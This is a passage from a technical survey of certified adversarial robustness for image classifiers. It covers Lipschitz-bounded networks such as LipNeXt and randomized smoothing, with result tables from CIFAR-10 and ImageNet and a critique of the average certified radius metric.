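The largest gains are on ImageNet. The next table includes LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network by Hu and colleagues. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The results for the two radii come from separate networks.

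| Network | Parameters | Generated images | l2 radius 36/255 (%) | l2 radius 1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies eight points more than LiResNet, but its standard accuracy is 22 points higher, so most of the improvement is in predictions it can't certify. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet trained with generated images, although BRONet is less than a twentieth of its size. LipNeXt might gain from generated images too, but Hu and colleagues didn't use them on ImageNet.

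To isolate the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths and depths on a random selection of 400 ImageNet classes. These are the results at l2 radius 1 for networks with 32 layers:

| Width | Parameters (approximate) | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
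| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Doubling the number of parameters adds almost two points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helps much less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers raises certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Certified accuracy grows steadily but slowly, and standard accuracy rises faster, so the gap widens from 17.6 to 21.7 points. Even if the trend continued that far, certified accuracy would take about twelve more doublings, or some four trillion parameters, to reach the largest network's present standard accuracy.

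On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network without adding data soon stops helping. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowers it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues found that in still larger networks, standard accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to overfitting and add generated images to counter it. With those images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raises standard accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy by 2.5 points at 36/255, but by less than one point at 108/255.

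This conflicts with a claim by Béthune and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz networks can be arbitrarily large without a risk of overfitting, provided the margin is chosen well. Their argument uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can fit with arbitrary labels. They prove that it stays finite for 1-Lipschitz functions with a fixed margin, whatever the size of the network. But for all possible 32 by 32 colour images and a margin of 36/255, their formula gives a limit of more than 10^6,000, which is too high to rule out overfitting on 50,000 images.

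### Limits that remain

For l2 perturbations, better activation functions have dealt with the known weakness of ReLU, and LipNeXt has made it feasible to train billion-parameter networks. Neither has solved generalisation. Prach and Lampert's network certified most of its CIFAR-10 training images but far fewer test images, so it needed little extra capacity to fit the training data. The cause is less clear on ImageNet, because Hu and colleagues don't report certified accuracy on the training images. The steady gains from extra width suggest that those networks are still too small.

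Missing proofs are only part of the problem. Chiron and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10. It has 86.99% standard accuracy and 61.88% accuracy under attack at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 76.93% and 53.04% for LiST with an offset of 3. Accuracy under attack doesn't depend on certificates, so the nine-point difference in it must come from the classifiers themselves. The two networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the Lipschitz constraint may not account for all of that difference.

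The constraint also excludes the attention layers used in most large transformers. These layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built Lipschitz-bounded substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

LipNeXt's progress doesn't carry over to the l-infinity benchmarks. To cover the whole l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate must have a radius of at least 1.74, which requires a margin of about 2.5 in a 1-Lipschitz network. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is already down to 55.8% at an l2 radius of 0.42.

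## Why does randomized smoothing lose accuracy?

Randomized smoothing loses accuracy because the network has to classify images with heavy random noise added. A larger certified radius needs more noise, and more noise hides the details that distinguish similar classes. Smoothing places no restriction on the network's layers, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that interval bounds and Lipschitz constraints cause.

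### From votes to a radius

Most work on smoothing uses a certificate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved for any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. If that class has a probability p above one half, the label can't change under any l2 perturbation shorter than

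radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and the radius is 0.21, which is enough for the usual 36/255 (0.14).

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that would produce the same votes:

1. A perturbation of length t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t.
2. The votes show only that the base classifier returns the top class on a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the moved cloud loses the most votes if the base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation.
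3. That boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. When the centre of the cloud reaches it, half the copies are on each side and the vote is tied.

Knowing p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius, because the base classifier might have this flat boundary. A neural network usually doesn't, so its smoothed version may be robust beyond the certified radius.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz methods because averaging over noise gives any network a bounded slope. When the image moves by t, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most t/σ.

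The usual procedure also treats every vote against the top class as a vote for a single rival. Suppose the top class gets 45% of the votes and nine others get about 6% each. The usual procedure certifies nothing because 45% is below one half. A more general formula by Cohen and colleagues, which uses the runner-up's probability, gives a radius of 0.71σ.

### The ceiling set by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence bound with a failure probability of 0.001. If all n copies get the same label, the bound reaches its maximum of 0.001^(1/n), because a class with a lower probability would be predicted for all n copies less than 0.1% of the time. For 100,000 copies, the maximum bound is 0.99993, so the largest certifiable radius is 3.8σ.

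| Noisy copies | Largest radius they can certify |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of the input, so the only practical way to reach a large radius is to increase σ. At smaller radii, using a finite sample reduces the certified radius very little. If 80% of 100,000 copies agree at σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.207, compared with 0.210 if the true agreement rate were known to be 80%.

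### What more noise costs

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares networks at three noise levels. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for base classifiers trained in the ordinary way, on images with the same kind of noise added. The radius-0 column is in effect the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 (%) | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 1.5 (%) | 2.0 (%) |
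| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers standard accuracy by 30 points. Accuracy also falls along each row, because a larger radius requires the correct class to win a larger share of the votes. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires about 97.7%.

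Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. If each object is four times as wide and four times as tall in pixels, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. This may be why standard accuracy on ImageNet is still 57.2% at σ = 0.5, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

A summary table by Cohen and colleagues understates how much standard accuracy is lost on ImageNet. For σ = 0.5, it lists 57% standard accuracy and 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9. Sun and colleagues report 19.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0, where standard accuracy is only 43.6%.

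### When separation is enough

Smoothing doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose each of two classes consists of a single point, the points are 2r apart, and the base classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between them. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ), so the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(Φ(r/σ)), which equals r for every σ. With r = 1, 97.7% of noisy copies stay on the correct side at σ = 0.5 and 59.9% at σ = 4, but both certify a radius of 1 if the probabilities are known exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, whatever the value of σ.

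The CIFAR-10 training images are also far enough apart for smoothing, since almost all pairs with different labels are more than 4 apart in l2. If two images are 4 apart and σ is 0.25, a noisy copy of one is closer to the other only when the noise along the line between them exceeds 2, or eight standard deviations, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A base classifier that looks up the nearest training image would label practically every noisy copy correctly, and smoothing would certify almost all of the training set up to a radius of 0.95, the ceiling set by sampling.

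Like the other lookup classifiers, this one would fail on new images. Noise at these levels leaves enough information to match a noisy copy to its stored photograph, but it can hide features that classifying a new photograph depends on, such as the shape of an ear.

### Class regions that shrink

Randomized smoothing can lose accuracy even on well-separated classes when one class surrounds another in many directions. Suppose class A is a single point and class B is every point at distance 2r from it. A classifier that labels the ball of radius r around that point as A is perfectly robust at every radius below r.

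In 3,072 dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 55σ. Once σ exceeds r/55, most noisy copies of A's point land outside the ball of radius r around it, and the smoothed classifier labels everything B. With less noise, A's point keeps its label, but 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ. Even the best choice of σ therefore certifies A's point to a radius of less than 0.07r.

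A better base classifier would give A a larger ball to compensate for the noise:

1. The squared distance from A's point to its noisy copies averages 3,072σ², with a standard deviation of about 78σ².
2. For noisy copies of a point in B, the average squared distance is 4r² higher.
3. The base classifier can put its threshold between the two averages, but when σ is large compared with r, the spread of the distances hides the difference.

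With the best threshold and noise level, smoothing over 100,000 noisy copies certifies both classes at a radius of only about 0.3r. It would recover the full radius with unlimited copies and very little noise.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) proves that every bounded class region shrinks when σ is large enough. With two classes, so does any unbounded region that fits inside a half-space, unless it is itself a half-space. The paper also calculates that a class region inside the smallest ball containing all valid images disappears by σ = 0.708. This evidently doesn't happen to trained networks, since smoothing with σ = 1.0 still gives 51.5% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Noisy copies of images have pixel values outside the valid range, so training on them can extend the class regions beyond that range.

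Smoothing gives far worse results when the network was trained without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and found zero accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one class. For networks trained with noise, accuracy on cats was 67% at σ = 0.12 and 22% at σ = 1.0. The most accurate class was automobiles at the lower noise level, with 92%, and ships at the higher one, with 68%.

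Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance between classes to shrinking regions. But noise also hides the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so even the best possible classifier of noisy images would probably do worse on cats than on ships. Their experiment doesn't separate these two causes. At σ = 1.0, training on 10 noisy copies of each image at a time instead of one raised the lowest class accuracy from 22% to 28%, so poor training accounts for some of the loss, but using 50 copies lowered that accuracy to 3%.

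### The dimension barrier for l-infinity

An l2 certificate also covers l-infinity perturbations, but only small ones. The l-infinity radius is the l2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees only

0.5 / √3,072 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255.

The highest certified accuracy in Sun and colleagues' comparison at an l2 radius of 1.75 is 23.1%, far below SortNet's 40.39%. That radius is just large enough to cover the usual l∞ radius of 8/255.

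Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value. If the base classifier uses only the sum of all d pixel values, the noise mostly cancels out and typically changes this sum by about σ × √d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by ε × d. The vote can therefore change once ε is of the order of σ/√d.

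If the top class has 80% of the votes and its only rival has the rest, the formula limits the l-infinity radius for any such noise to at most 1.9 times that of Gaussian noise with the same σ. If the top class has 99%, the limit rises to three times. Uniform noise does much worse. With σ = 0.5, it can't certify a radius of even 0.15/255 on CIFAR-10, however lopsided the vote.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers noise of any kind, including noise correlated between pixels. If smoothing with the noise certifies a fixed l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier, the noise's variance must grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, for 99% of those values. This is because the noise distribution must stay almost the same under every permitted shift, and some shifts have an l2 length of ε ×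 √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that converting an l2 certificate into an l-infinity one is almost the best that smoothing can do.

However, this bound is weak for images as small as CIFAR-10's. For a radius of 8/255 and a vote of at least 75% to 25%, it requires an average noise level of only about 0.09 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise needs 2.6. So the theorem establishes how the problem grows with dimension, but it does not rule out a better kind of noise for small images.

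Both barriers apply to certificates that use only the votes. A certificate that also used some information about the base classifier could rule out the classifier that only adds up pixel values. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead smooths in a lower-dimensional space, so an attacker can't use directions in which the images hardly vary.

Dimension doesn't limit l2 certificates in the same way. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the l2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d, but for Gaussian noise another factor grows with √d, so the limit stays near 5σ in any high dimension.

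### Removing the noise first

The certificate holds for any base classifier, including one that first removes noise from the image. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model removed the noise in a single pass, using the step whose noise level matches σ. Neither network needed robustness training.

The next table compares their ImageNet results with ordinary noise training in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

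| l2 radius | Noise training (%) | Diffusion denoiser (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 66.7 / 49.4 | 82.8 / 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 / 37.2 | 77.1 / 54.3 |
| 2.0 | 43.6 / 19.4 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 43.6 / 12.2 | 60.0 / 13.1 |

Both columns use the same certificate, so the 22-point gain at radius 0.5 comes entirely from a better base classifier. Much of the accuracy loss in earlier smoothed networks at this radius was therefore avoidable. At radius 3.0 the gain is only one point, which suggests that noise is the main obstacle there.

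On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. The best scores at the same radii in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't include denoisers, are 69.1%, 59.3% and 38.9%. The denoising method scores higher at the two smaller radii but lower at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues also used a large classifier pre-trained on other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denoising.

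Later methods use more computation for denoising or choose the noise level more carefully. DensePure, by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, denoises each noisy copy several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin combine several noise levels instead of fixing one σ for every image. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 and found only three that improved certified accuracy at every radius. One of the three introduced consistency purification, a diffusion method.

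### When the average radius improves and accuracy falls

Many smoothing papers judge a method by its average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. Sun and colleagues show that this rewards extra robustness on easy images much more than correct labels on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising the correct class's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, the same amount as raising it from zero to 76%.

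A classifier that always gives the same answer can therefore score well. Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier, on two equally common classes, with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image. With σ = 1, the ranking depends on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier, average radius | 90% on every image, average radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
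| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies the constant classifier always wins, although it is wrong on half the images.

Sun and colleagues then designed a training method to exploit this weakness. It discards hard images partway through training, samples easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it narrowly beat CAT-RS, the previous leader in their comparison:

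| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 1.75 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Their method has standard accuracy nine points lower than ordinary noise training. So part of the gap between smoothed and ordinary classifiers comes from optimising for large radii, and anyone interested only in small radii could avoid that part. But the gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress.

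Neglecting hard images isn't always harmful. At σ = 0.25, discarding them without the other two changes lowered standard accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. At σ = 1.0, the same change lowered standard accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, which makes such trade-offs visible.

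### Cheaper certificates

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once and approximates its response to noise as linear. It uses this approximation to derive a distribution over class probabilities, then samples from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nearly a tenth of the computation per image and without training the network on noise.

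It is doubtful that the formal guarantee still holds, although Lin and colleagues claim it does. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but the certificate needs a bound on the true probability under noise. A straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, which is more than the average distance to the nearest image of another class. Some of the gain in certified accuracy could therefore come from the approximation overstating this probability.

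Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. They replace the certificate with a quick test on one noisy copy of each image, calibrated on a separate set of images. On average over future images and calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs pass the test after an attack has changed their label. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular image or class.

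A faster test can't recover the accuracy lost to noise, because the smoothed classifier still has to label the same noisy images. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5, standard smoothing with 2,000 copies certifies 70.06% of predictions, right or wrong, and has a certified accuracy of 56.08%. The quick test approves 56.11% of predictions and needs 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full certificate to check the predictions that fail the quick test raises the approved share to 72.35%, at an average of 829 runs per image. This total can exceed 70.06% because the quick test may approve predictions that the full certificate can't prove robust.
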